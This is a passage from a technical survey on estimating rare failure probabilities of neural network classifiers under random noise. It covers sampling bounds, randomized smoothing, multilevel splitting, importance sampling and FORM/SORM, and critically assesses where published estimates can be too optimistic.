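Anderson and Sojoudi compared their method with PROVEN, the weight-based method of Weng and colleagues. On a digit classifier with layers of 1,024 units and uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, the smallest sampled margin averaged 34 at L = 0.001. PROVEN's guaranteed margin averaged −111, so it certified nothing. The comparison is rough, however. At noise of up to 0.01, PROVEN's guaranteed margin (69) was almost twice the smallest sampled margin (37), which should not happen if both refer to the same images and wrong classes.

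Each margin also covers only one randomly chosen wrong class. The figures are averages over ten images, so a positive figure does not show that every image passed.

To handle several requirements at once, Anderson and Sojoudi divide both L and δ by the number of requirements and draw separate samples for each requirement. With nine wrong classes, L = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this takes about 2.4 million samples in total. The score function s already takes the maximum over all wrong classes, so 25,026 samples are still enough when using s.

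The samples must be drawn independently from the real input model, so an assessor cannot concentrate them where failures seem likely. If the real input model is one of q known candidates, the assessor can run the method on each with allowed error δ/q and keep the worst margin.

### CC-Cert's empirical Chernoff bound

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, aim for much smaller bounds from a few thousand samples. They consider random rotations, brightness changes and other image transformations. Let Z be the largest change that a transformation causes in any of the network's class probabilities, and let d be half the gap between the two highest probabilities on the original image. The predicted class cannot change while Z < d. For every t > 0, therefore,

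p ≤ P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(td).

The last step is the Chernoff–Cramér bound. It is certain, but the expectation E[exp(tZ)] is unknown, so CC-Cert estimates it:

1. Apply 200 random transformations and average exp(tZ) over them.
2. Calculate the bound for 500 values of t and keep the smallest.
3. Repeat the first two steps 30 times with new transformations.
4. Take the largest of the 30 results and divide it by 0.9.

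The method uses 6,000 samples in total. Pautov and colleagues report many bounds below 10⁻¹⁰, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bound after 6,000 samples without a failure is 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence. They attribute the smaller bounds to the extra information in Z, which the Clopper–Pearson bound does not use.

But that information is about the transformations in the sample, and an assumption has to cover the rest. The theorem assumes that exp(tZ) has a positively skewed distribution and a coefficient of variation C (standard deviation divided by mean) of about 1. With the settings above, the probability that the estimate falls below the true Chernoff–Cramér bound is then at most

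(1 + 2/C²)⁻³⁰.

For C = 1 this is 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. For C = 10 it is 55%, so the guarantee is nearly worthless.

Rare failures make C large. Suppose d = 0.4 and Z is 0.1 for all transformations except one in 10,000, for which Z = 1 and the network fails. The true p is 10⁻⁴. In 55% of runs, none of the 6,000 samples is a failure. In those runs, every average is exp(0.1t), and the reported bound is exp(−0.3t)/0.9. At t = 100 this is 10⁻¹³, a billion times too low, and larger values of t reduce it further. The true C at t = 100 is about 100, but a sample with no failures gives an estimate of zero, so the assessor cannot detect the problem from the data.

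There is a second gap, because the theorem treats t as fixed although the algorithm picks the most favourable t after seeing the samples.

One published result also looks suspicious. For scaling combined with brightness changes, CC-Cert certified 10.4% of the CIFAR-10 images at the 10⁻¹⁰ level for an ordinarily trained network, but only 10.2% withstood a coarse grid search over the same transformations. If both figures refer to the same 500 images, at least one certified image had a failure that was easy to find. An assessor should therefore treat a CC-Cert bound as a point estimate unless there is independent evidence about C, and should report the Clopper–Pearson bound from the same samples next to it.

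### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses the same binomial bound to certify resistance to deliberate changes. The method replaces the original network f with a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f predicts most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ disturbs the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an input as follows:

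1. Draw 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh copies and count how often f predicts another class.
3. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound b on the probability of another class, with δ = 0.001.
4. If b is below ½, certify that g predicts the same class for every input within distance R = −σΦ⁻¹(b). Otherwise abstain.

The fresh samples in step 2 matter because the first 100 have already influenced the choice of class.

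The formula for R is the same as in the linear example because, among all networks with the same probability b, the one most vulnerable to a given shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Without any assumption about f, a shift of length r leaves the most common class with a probability of at least Φ(−Φ⁻¹(b) − r/σ), which is above ½ as long as r < R.

The number of samples limits the radius R. If all 100,000 copies get the same class, b is 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ and R is 3.81σ. If every sample gets the same class, a radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 samples, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

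The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to f. For example, f could fail at every point within 20σ of a clean 784-pixel picture and nowhere else. Gaussian noise has a typical length of 28σ, and the probability that it is shorter than 20σ is below 10⁻³⁰. So g classifies the picture correctly and receives a certificate with radius 3.81σ, although f is wrong on the picture itself. To benefit from the certificate, the user has to deploy g, which requires running f on many noisy copies of the input for each prediction.

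This takes time and reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% accuracy with σ = 0.25 and certified 49% of the test images as correct out to a radius of 0.5. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Predicting a label from 100 copies without certifying it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images.

In smoothing, σ is a design choice, so b describes how often f fails under real noise only if that noise is Gaussian with the same σ.

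Smoothing is still a leading method for certifying large networks, and Voráček described it in 2024 as the strongest at the time. Current versions put a denoiser in front of the classifier, usually a pretrained diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise). *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combines a diffusion model with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean ImageNet images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the denoiser estimates the added noise incorrectly, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to withstand this error gave the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (December 2025) uses the same kind of denoiser but varies the noise level between inputs.

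### How valid bounds become optimistic

The binomial bound holds for a single test whose plan was fixed in advance. Three common practices break this condition, and each makes the reported bound fall below the true failure probability more often than the stated confidence level allows.

The first is to stop when the result looks good. Suppose that p is just above 10⁻³ and the assessor wants to show p < 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. A single test with 4,603 samples and no failures allowed passes the network wrongly in 1% of cases, which, as Voráček points out, already uses up the whole allowed error. If the assessor responds to a failure by continuing to 6,640 samples and accepting one failure, and then if necessary to 8,400 and accepting two, each test is valid by itself, but the combined procedure passes the network wrongly in about 2% of cases. Discarding failed runs and starting again, up to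 ten runs in total, raises the figure to almost 10%.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives a bound after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these bounds are correct at once, so the assessor can stop at any time. In one of Voráček's constructions, a hypothetical gambler bets on each outcome at odds that would be fair if p had a certain value. If p has that value, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ times the starting amount is at most δ. The assessor can therefore rule out any value of p for which the money grows that much.

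Because this construction allows sampling to stop early, it needs about 9,800 samples without a failure to show p < 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, instead of 4,603. But it saves samples when the answer is clear early. For smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers, Voráček needed 531 samples on average to decide whether a radius of 0.5 was certifiable, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method and the usual fixed number of 100,000.

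Some assessors also choose the noise size after seeing the samples. Baluta and colleagues define "adversarial hardness" as the largest noise size at which PROVERO still returns "yes". They found that it correlates well with the size of the smallest successful attack (0.86 on average for one attack and 0.84 for another), which makes it useful for comparing networks. They also attach 99% confidence to it, but that confidence applies to each run of PROVERO, not to the whole search. If an assessor tries 11 noise sizes whose failure probabilities are all just above the limit, the chance that at least one passes can reach 10%.

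A simple remedy is to fix the list of sizes in advance, start with the smallest, use fresh samples for each size and stop at the first one that does not pass. The chance of any wrong pass is then at most δ without correction, because a wrong pass can occur only if the first bad size on the list passes. A search that jumps back and forth between sizes needs a correction.

The third habit is to ignore how many inputs were tested. With 1,000 inputs and 99% confidence for each, about 10 bounds may be wrong. Such errors hardly affect an overall accuracy figure. Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with an allowed error of 0.001 each, so about 10 certificates, or 0.1%, may be wrong. The errors matter much more to someone who relies on individual certificates. If p is just above the limit for all 1,000 inputs, about 10 inputs pass and are wrongly certified.

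To be 99% confident that all 1,000 bounds hold, the assessor can divide the allowed error by 1,000, which gives δ = 10⁻⁵ for each input. The number of samples grows only with ln(1/δ), so a limit of 10⁻³ requires 11,508 clean samples per input instead of 4,603, or 2.5 times as many.

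## Estimating very rare failures by multilevel splitting

When p is very small, the network handles nearly all plain samples correctly, so they provide little information about failures. Multilevel splitting starts with samples of ordinary noise, keeps those closest to failing, and makes altered copies of them. It repeats the selection and copying until many of the samples fail.

Multilevel splitting is much older than its use on neural networks. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, trace it to work in the 1950s on particle transmission and the shapes of polymer molecules. Engineers call one version subset simulation, which *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies to language models.

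### One rare event as a series of common ones

Choose a rising series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K for the score, with L_K = 0. A score can reach 0 only if it also reaches every lower level, so

p = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Each factor can be large even when p is tiny. In the linear example with τ = 4.75, one disturbance in ten has a score of at least −3.47. Of those, one in ten reaches −2.42. The next levels are −1.66, −1.03 and −0.49, each reached by one in ten of the disturbances that reached the level before. Of the disturbances that reach −0.49, 10.2% reach 0 and fail. Multiplying the six factors gives 0.1⁵ × 0.102 = 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, the exact value of p. A few thousand samples are enough to estimate a probability of one in ten, so six such estimates can replace a search for a one-in-a-million event.

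For a given number of levels, the result is most precise when the factors are equal, as Cérou and Guyader explain for the case of independent estimates. An assessor cannot place the levels this way in advance without knowing the distribution of the scores, so the adaptive version sets each level from the current samples. Cérou and Guyader prove that with a large number of samples, the adaptive version is as precise as a version with the best possible fixed levels.

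### The adaptive algorithm

Webb and colleagues brought this version to neural networks. With their usual setting, which keeps the top tenth of the samples, it works as follows:

1. Draw N disturbed inputs from the input model, and start the running estimate at 1.
2. Rank the samples by score. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth reach, or at 0 if that score is positive.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of samples at or above the level.
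4. If the level is 0, stop and report the running estimate. If the running estimate has fallen below a floor P_min, stop and report zero.
5. Discard the samples below the level and copy survivors at random until there are N samples again.
6. Move every sample by M Markov chain steps, then return to step 2.

Step 6 is needed because step 5 leaves about ten copies of each survivor, and identical copies add no information. A Markov chain step proposes a small random change to a sample. With uniform noise, the sample moves if the new point is still within the permitted noise and its score is at or above the level; otherwise it stays where it is. For other input models, the step also compares the density q at the two points and sometimes rejects a move to a less likely one. These steps leave the target distribution unchanged, and after enough of them a copy is practically independent of its parent.

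If the proposed change is too large, nearly every proposal falls below the level, and if it is too small, the copies stay close together. Webb and colleagues adjust its size separately for each sample, aiming to accept about 23% of proposals.

The floor P_min is needed because p may be exactly zero, in which case the levels would keep rising forever without reaching 0. The running estimate can only fall, so once it is below P_min, the final estimate would be too. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set P_min to e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, so a run that has not reached 0 stops after 109 levels.

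A reported zero therefore shows only that the estimate is below P_min, not that p is. When the result is positive, the run has found failing inputs, which prove that p is positive or at least that failures exist. Engineers can also inspect these inputs or use them for further training.

### Cost compared with plain sampling

Suppose that the N samples at each level were independent. Each estimated factor would then have a relative variance (the variance divided by the square of the true value) of (1 − ρ)/(ρN), where ρ is the share of samples kept. Small relative variances add up when independent factors are multiplied together, so over K levels the total is about

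K(1 − ρ)/(ρN).

The relative variance of plain sampling is about 1/(Np). With p = 10⁻⁶, ρ = 0.1 and N = 10,000, splitting has a relative variance of 6 × 9/10,000 = 0.0054, or a typical error of 7%. Plain sampling needs 185 million samples for the same precision.

The comparison is less favourable once it includes the Markov chain steps. Each step requires running the network, so the total is about N·M·K runs. The last column of the table uses M = 1,000, a common choice in the experiments of Webb and colleagues.

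| p | Typical error of ideal splitting | Plain samples for the same error | Ideal splitting, independent samples | Splitting with 1,000 chain steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5% | 370,000 | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 7% | 185 million | 60,000 | 60 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9% | 120 billion | 90,000 | 90 million |
| 10⁻¹² | 10% | 93 trillion | 120,000 | 120 million |

At a failure probability of 10⁻³, plain sampling requires much less computation than splitting. At 10⁻⁶, splitting requires less, but only by a factor of three, and an assessor may prefer plain sampling because it gives an exact confidence bound. Splitting becomes attractive at 10⁻⁹ and below, where plain sampling requires too much computation for most networks.

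A larger ρ reduces the ideal variance for a given N, but requires more levels. Webb and colleagues compared ρ = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 and found that the larger values made the estimates less accurate, especially for rarer failures. This is likely because each extra level can add error from imperfectly moved copies. On their small test network, the number of chain steps made little difference with ρ = 0.1 but mattered a lot with the larger values.

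### Tests against verification and plain sampling

The most informative test used the collision-detection network mentioned earlier, which has only six inputs. Webb and colleagues ran splitting on all 500 properties with 10,000 samples and 1,000 chain steps. It found a violation for each of the 172 properties that have one, including the 8 that plain sampling had missed with ten billion samples, and returned an estimate of zero for the other 328. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

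The estimated probabilities also agreed with plain sampling for the more common violations. Splitting found the eight violations that plain sampling missed, but the test could not confirm their estimated probabilities, because ten billion draws without a violation imply only that p is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 95% confidence. Any smaller estimate is consistent with that result.

Webb and colleagues then tested two image classifiers under uniform noise, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 units and was tested on ten images. The digit classifier needed 250 chain steps for acceptable accuracy and 1,000 for high accuracy. The CIFAR-10 classifier, which has about four times as many inputs, needed more steps for similar accuracy, and they tried up to 2,000. Rarer failures also required more steps.

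For a third network, a DenseNet with about two million parameters, N was reduced to 300 because of the network's size. The splitting estimates took 5 to 15 minutes each and agreed with plain estimates that took about an hour.

These checks cover only noise levels at which failures are common enough to estimate by plain sampling. For rarer failures, Webb and colleagues compared shorter splitting runs with their longest ones. Small differences between these runs show that the estimate has stopped changing as runs get longer, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with an independent method.

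### The Last Particle test

Often an assessor needs to know only whether p is below some critical value p_c. In 2021, Tit and colleagues adapted a variant of splitting called Last Particle to this question. It replaces one sample at a time:

1. Draw N samples from the input model.
2. Find the sample with the lowest score and make that score the new level.
3. If the level is above 0, all samples fail. Stop and reject the network.
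4. Otherwise replace the lowest sample with a copy of one of the others and move the copy by t Markov chain steps, keeping its score above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2. If the level is still not above 0 after m rounds, pass the network.

The guarantee depends on how the levels are spaced. For a random input with score S, define E = −ln P(s(X) > S), the negative logarithm of the chance that a new input scores higher. E has an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the network. The lowest of N such values is on average 1/N. Since the exponential distribution is memoryless, each later level is on average 1/N above the previous one, until the levels reach ln(1/p), where failures begin.

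The number of levels below 0 therefore has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). To keep the probability of a wrong pass to at most α, the assessor chooses m so that a Poisson variable with mean N ln(1/p_c) reaches m with probability at most α. For p_c = 10⁻¹⁰, α = 0.01 and N = 2, the mean is 46 and m is 64. With t = 40 steps per round, the test runs the network about 2,600 times, whereas plain sampling needs 46 billion samples without a failure to support the same claim.

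A small N reduces the computation needed but makes the test less accurate. With N = 2, a network whose true p is 10⁻¹², one hundredth of the limit, passes only 13% of the time. With N = 20 and m = 512, it passes 96% of the time, but the test takes eight times as much computation.

This guarantee holds for any number of samples N, even N = 2. But it assumes that every replacement is an independent draw from the inputs above the current level. Tit and colleagues prove that the levels approach the ideal distribution exponentially fast as t grows, provided the proposed moves can reach every region with some minimum probability. The theorem does not specify how large t must be for a particular network. Moreover, with N = 2, each replacement starts as a copy of the only other sample.

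Too few steps make the test optimistic. If the copies barely move, the level rises so slowly that the m rounds run out before it reaches 0, and the network passes.

Experiments on aircraft collision avoidance suggest that this can happen. Tit and colleagues tested 45 networks on five properties each, with N = 2, t = 40 and p_c = 10⁻⁵⁰, and compared the results with those of the verifier ERAN. The test passed all 107 cases that ERAN had proved safe. It also passed 9 of the 112 that ERAN had refused to certify, with the same decisions in all ten repetitions.

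Tit and colleagues conclude that p_c was not low enough and that failures exist but have a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. This is hard to believe for networks with only five inputs. A compact region with that probability would span about 10⁻¹⁰ of the permitted range in each input, which is finer than 32-bit arithmetic can resolve. It seems more likely that the samples never reached the failures, unless the failures lie along the edge of the permitted inputs. Ten runs gave identical answers, but that does not rule this out, because every run has the same weakness.

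The larger networks had no such check. For each network, the test was applied to 100 photographs and used about 1,000 to 1,500 network runs per photograph to decide whether p was below 10⁻¹⁵. ResNet50 passed on 81% of the photographs with noise of up to 0.02 and on 59% with noise of up to 0.06. These decisions are reliable only if 20 chain steps per replacement are enough in a space of roughly 150,000 input dimensions.

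Tied scores can cause a similar error. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) includes a simulation of a randomly drifting particle in which several samples often share the lowest score. A version of the algorithm that replaced only one of them per round gave an average estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻¹², although the true probability was 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each round lowered the estimate, even when the remaining ties kept the level from rising. For classifiers, ties can arise when the score uses class probabilities that the computer rounds to exactly 0 or 1, so using the unrounded class scores is safer.

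### Guiding the samples with gradients

Random steps do not use the gradient of the score, the direction in which it rises fastest, although this is easy to compute for a neural network. In 2023, Tit and colleagues built a sampler that does use it. Gradients help little with the hard levels of ordinary splitting, where a sample is either in or out, so the method replaces the levels with a smooth weighting that increasingly favours samples closer to failure.

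Let V(x) be the distance of the score below 0, so that V(x) = −s(x) for a correct prediction and V(x) = 0 for a failure. For a number β ≥ 0, the sampler aims at the density

q_β(x) = q(x) · exp(−βV(x)) / Z_β,

where Z_β is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. At β = 0 this is the input model. As β grows, correct predictions lose weight, until in the limit only failures remain and Z_β equals p. The sampler raises β in stages from β₀ = 0 and estimates p as a product of averages:

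p = E₀[exp(−(β₁ − β₀)V)] · E₁[exp(−(β₂ − β₁)V)] · …,

where E_k is the average over inputs drawn with β = β_k, and the last factor is the share of samples that fail.

At each stage, the method picks the next β so that the sample weights do not become too unequal. It then discards samples at random, with those far from failure most likely to be discarded, and replaces them with copies of the remaining samples. Finally, it moves all samples by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats each sample as a ball rolling over a landscape whose low points are likely inputs close to failure. The ball gets a random push, rolls for several steps under the influence of the slope, and stops at a proposed new position. An accept-or-reject rule corrects for errors in the simulated motion. A simpler variant, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), takes a single step per push.

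Tit and colleagues first tried the sampler on the linear example, where the answer is known. At p = 10⁻⁶ it was more accurate than splitting for small budgets, but the advantage disappeared as the budget grew. At 10⁻¹² it was clearly better at every budget, even though they counted each gradient as two network runs.

They also prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over infinitely many runs equals p. The proof treats the sequence of β values as fixed, but the algorithm chooses it from the samples. The method has no finite-sample guarantee like the Last Particle test's, and it does not work for models without gradients, such as random forests.

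### Evidence that splitting estimates can be far too low

The same paper contains the clearest evidence that splitting can underestimate the probability of failure. Tit and colleagues ran the published code of Webb and colleagues on four problems with uniform noise, repeating each setting 50 or 100 times.

| Network and noise | Reference value of p | Estimates from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, up to 0.15 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Far too low with few chain steps; close to the reference from 500 steps |
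| Digit classifier, up to 0.18 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | Too low with few steps, rising towards the reference |
| MobileNetV2, up to 0.13 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Too low, especially with few steps; some zeros with 64 samples and 20 steps |
| ResNet18, up to 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | Zero, even with many samples and steps |

The errors are large. For the first problem, Tit and colleagues plot the estimates and their spread on a scale that extends below 10⁻³², which is sixteen orders of magnitude under the reference. The gradient-guided sampler came close to the reference with 5 to 10 steps, but its estimate was also too low with a single step.

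The ResNet18 result is the most worrying in practice. The algorithm reports zero only after its running estimate has dropped below P_min, so the levels must have stalled long before reaching the boundary. An assessor would have read the result as extreme robustness. One million plain samples without a failure would have given a much weaker but correct upper bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence.

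Webb and colleagues used far larger budgets than those in the comparison, so it does not show that their published figures are wrong. Their standard setting was 10,000 samples, and they used 1,000 steps or more for their most accurate image estimates. Tit and colleagues used at most 1,024 samples. On the hardest digit problem, their runs with 200 steps or more used only 8 or 16 samples. Keeping the top tenth of 16 samples leaves only one, from which all the others are copied. At Webb and colleagues' standard setting with 1,000 steps, this problem would take about 160 million network runs, about 40 times the largest budget in the comparison.

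So splitting fails on these problems when the budget is small, but a small budget is what makes it attractive for large networks. Webb and colleagues did not test it on ImageNet classifiers, which have about 200 times as many input dimensions as the digit classifiers.

The reference values are estimates from long simulations. For the harder digit problem, Tit and colleagues ran their own sampler 200 times with 4,096 samples and 200 steps. Splitting runs with 500 or more steps agree with the resulting value, which supports it. If both methods missed a separate region of failures, a problem discussed in the next section, the true p is higher still and the short splitting runs underestimated it by even more. The value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ would be easy to check independently, since a billion plain samples should contain about 170 failures.

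### Slow mixing

A Markov chain mixes slowly when its state still depends on its starting point after many steps. In splitting, slow mixing keeps the copies close to the samples they were copied from. The top tenth then score only slightly higher than the rest, so the next level is only slightly higher than the last, but the algorithm still multiplies the running estimate by 0.1.

In the linear example, the level should rise from −3.47 to 0 in five further rounds. If it rises only half as far per round, reaching 0 takes about ten, and the estimate is about 10⁻¹¹ instead of 10⁻⁶. Each round still looks normal, with a tenth of the samples surviving.

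Poor moves alone are enough to make the estimates too low. Tit and colleagues tested a version of their own sampler that differs only in making random moves instead of gradient-guided ones. Its estimates were too low on the harder digit problem with few steps, and clearly too low on MobileNetV2 with as many steps as the gradient-guided version used.

Random moves usually explore more slowly when a network has more inputs. A large random change to thousands of pixels nearly always lowers the score of a sample that is unusually close to failure, so the accepted changes have to be small. Consistent with this, Webb and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 needed more steps than handwritten digits. The later section on checking an estimate covers how to check whether a chain has run long enough.

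### Skew

Even an unbiased estimator can be too low in most runs. Suppose that an estimator returns 100p with probability 1% and zero otherwise. Its average is p, but each run has a 99% chance of being optimistic. Thirty independent runs would all return zero with probability 74%, and their perfect agreement would make the result look precise.

The Last Particle method has a milder form of the same problem when used as an estimator with N = 2. Each round halves the estimate, and in the ideal case the average estimate is exactly p. But for p = 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, the median estimate is 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, about 140 times too low, and around 94% of runs underestimate p. A few runs with very large estimates raise the average to p.

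*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* measured how extreme this can become for a particle moving at random between two valleys, using runs of 100 samples and three alternative score functions. With one score function, the average estimate over six million runs was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but it dropped to 9.1 × 10⁻¹² without the 1,000 largest estimates. About nine-tenths of the average therefore came from one run in 6,000. With a better score function, removing the 1,000 largest estimates lowered the average only from 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹.

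A few dozen runs with the poor score function would probably produce none of the large estimates. The average and the spread would then both be too small, and an error bar calculated from them would exclude the true value. The narrow error bars that Webb and colleagues obtained from 30 runs are therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than the agreement with plain sampling.

In ideal splitting, where the samples at every level are independent, skew shrinks quickly as N grows. For the digit problem with p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, a typical estimate would be about ten times too low with N = 32, but only about 7% too low with N = 1,024. Skew therefore cannot explain errors of many orders of magnitude at the larger sample sizes, and slow mixing must be the main cause there.

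The two problems are connected because dependent copies carry less information than the same number of independent samples. In the extreme case, with levels fixed in advance and no chain steps, splitting can find a failure only if one of the original N draws was a failure, so it is no better than plain sampling with N draws. The estimator is still unbiased, but with N = 10,000 and p = 10⁻⁶ it returns zero in at least 99% of runs.

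## Steering samples towards failures with importance sampling

Multilevel splitting moves samples towards failures in small steps, and its estimates are too low when those steps mix slowly. In importance sampling, the assessor instead draws independent samples from another distribution, under which the network fails often, and weights each failure to correct for the change of distribution.

### The weighted estimate

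Let g be the density of the new distribution, which statisticians call the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by g inside the integral for p gives

p = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] · w(x) · g(x) dx, with w(x) = q(x)/g(x).

p is the average of 1[s(x) ≥ 0] · w(x) over inputs from g. To estimate it, the assessor draws n inputs from g, runs the network on them, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. A failure that g makes 1,000 times more likely gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is unbiased if g is positive at every failing input that the input model can produce.

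In the linear example, a natural proposal is the same Gaussian moved to the nearest failure, τu. Half of the samples then fail, and the weight is exp(τ²/2 − τ u·x). At τ = 4.75, a failure right on the boundary has a weight of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The relative variance of a single sample is

exp(τ²) Φ(−2τ)/p² − 1 = 5.4,

so about 540 samples give a typical error of 10%. Plain sampling needs 98 million. At τ = 6, where p is a thousand times smaller, importance sampling still needs only about 690.

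Importance sampling gives a point estimate with a standard error, which the assessor calculates from the spread of the weights in the sample. It has no counterpart to the exact binomial bound, because the assessor cannot tell from a sample how large the weights are in regions it never reached.

The ideal proposal is the input model restricted to failures, g*(x) = 1[s(x) ≥ 0] q(x)/p. Every sample would then fail with weight exactly p, so one sample would be enough. *Multiscale Structural Reliability Analysis in high dimensions with Tensor Trains* (2026) explains that this proposal can't be used directly because its formula contains the unknown p. It can still guide the choice of a practical proposal, which should be placed where failures are most likely. For standard Gaussian noise, the most likely failure point is the failing input closest to the origin. This point can be hard to find. In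 the circuit-testing problems of *HOLMES* (2026), for example, each round of sampling yields at most a handful of failures among thousands of successes.

### Why weights degenerate in many dimensions

Suppose the assessor centres the proposal correctly but gives it a standard deviation σ of 1.1 instead of 1 in all 784 directions, perhaps to cover more ground. Each of the 783 directions parallel to the boundary then multiplies the average squared weight by

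σ²/√(2σ² − 1) = 1.0154.

A factor of 1.0154 matters little in one direction, but across 783 directions it compounds to about 160,000. Reaching a typical error of 10% then takes about 110 million samples, slightly more than plain sampling requires.

Most short runs would also underestimate the failure probability. The 783 directions multiply each sample's weight by a factor that averages 1 but has a median of about 1/1,800. A few hundred samples usually miss the rare large weights that make up most of the average.

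*Importance Sampling* (2015) states that in typical high-dimensional problems, the largest weight approaches 100% of the total unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A single sample then determines the estimate.

A proposal that only shifts the input model can avoid this collapse. Au and Beck (2003), in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, found that Gaussian proposals centred on most likely failure points work in many dimensions if their covariance stays close to that of the input model, but that proposals built from a preliminary batch of random samples generally do not. A recent slope-stability study, *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026), used such a shifted proposal with 200 random soil variables. From 300 samples it estimated a failure probability of 9.1 × 10⁻⁴, with an interval from 6.5 to 12 × 10⁻⁴.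 The same number of plain samples would probably have contained no failures. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) instead adapts the shape of the proposal, but mainly along a few directions.

### FORM and SORM

Structural engineers often skip the sampling. The first-order reliability method (FORM) finds the most likely failure point, measures its distance β from the origin, treats the boundary as flat and reports Φ(−β). The second-order method (SORM) adds a correction for curvature. In a common version,

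p ≈ Φ(−β) · Π (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2),

where the product runs over the d − 1 directions along the boundary. The curvature κᵢ is positive if the boundary bends away from the input in direction i and negative if it bends towards it.

In many dimensions, curvature in the boundary can change p greatly even when it is too slight to notice in any one direction. The table shows this for a boundary at distance 4.75, with 784 inputs and the same curvature in every direction. A radius of curvature of 1,000 is about 36 times the typical length of the noise.

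| Shape of the boundary | True p | FORM | SORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Bends away, radius 1,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Bends towards the input, radius 1,000 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Bends towards the input, radius 200 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻² |

FORM underestimates the failure probability whenever the boundary bends towards the input, by a factor of about 2,700 in the last row. SORM is much more accurate for gentle bends but overestimates the probability in the last row.

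SORM has a further problem with ReLU networks. Their scores are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the formula returns the FORM value. The scores bend only where the linear pieces meet, and the second derivatives are undefined there.

Importance sampling around the same point corrects both methods' estimates, because it runs each sample through the network itself to check whether it fails. In the last row of the table, a few thousand samples from the shifted Gaussian would give p to within about 10%.

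### Finding the failure point with an adversarial attack

Adversarial attacks already search for the nearest failure, so they can be used to find a neural network's most likely failure point. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses attacks to guide the proposal distribution. Thales' software package *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024) offers FORM and importance sampling with a choice of search methods, including attacks from the Foolbox library.

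Tit and Furon compared their method with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and concluded that theirs estimates p accurately for a variety of networks. The cross-entropy method needs no attack. Like splitting, it raises the score level in stages until the samples fail, but at each stage it fits a simple proposal distribution to the samples that reached that level.

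They state that the method depends on how well the attack works and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs. The linear example shows why the dependence on the attack matters. Suppose the attack stops at a point on the boundary off to one side, farther away than the nearest failure at 4.75.

| Distance of the point found | FORM | Importance samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 540 |
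| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7,200 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 440 million |

If the point is slightly misplaced, FORM underestimates the failure probability, while importance sampling only needs more samples. With the point at distance 6, however, importance sampling is less efficient than plain sampling, and a short run will usually give too low an estimate. Errors of this size are realistic. On Ford and colleagues' "miniature poodle" photograph, one attack stopped almost eight times farther away than another.

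The same arithmetic may explain the second limit. A sideways error of b standard deviations of the noise multiplies the required number of samples by about exp(b²). If the attack misplaces every input by 0.01 standard deviations, the factor is 1.08 for 784 inputs but more than 3 million for the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet photograph.

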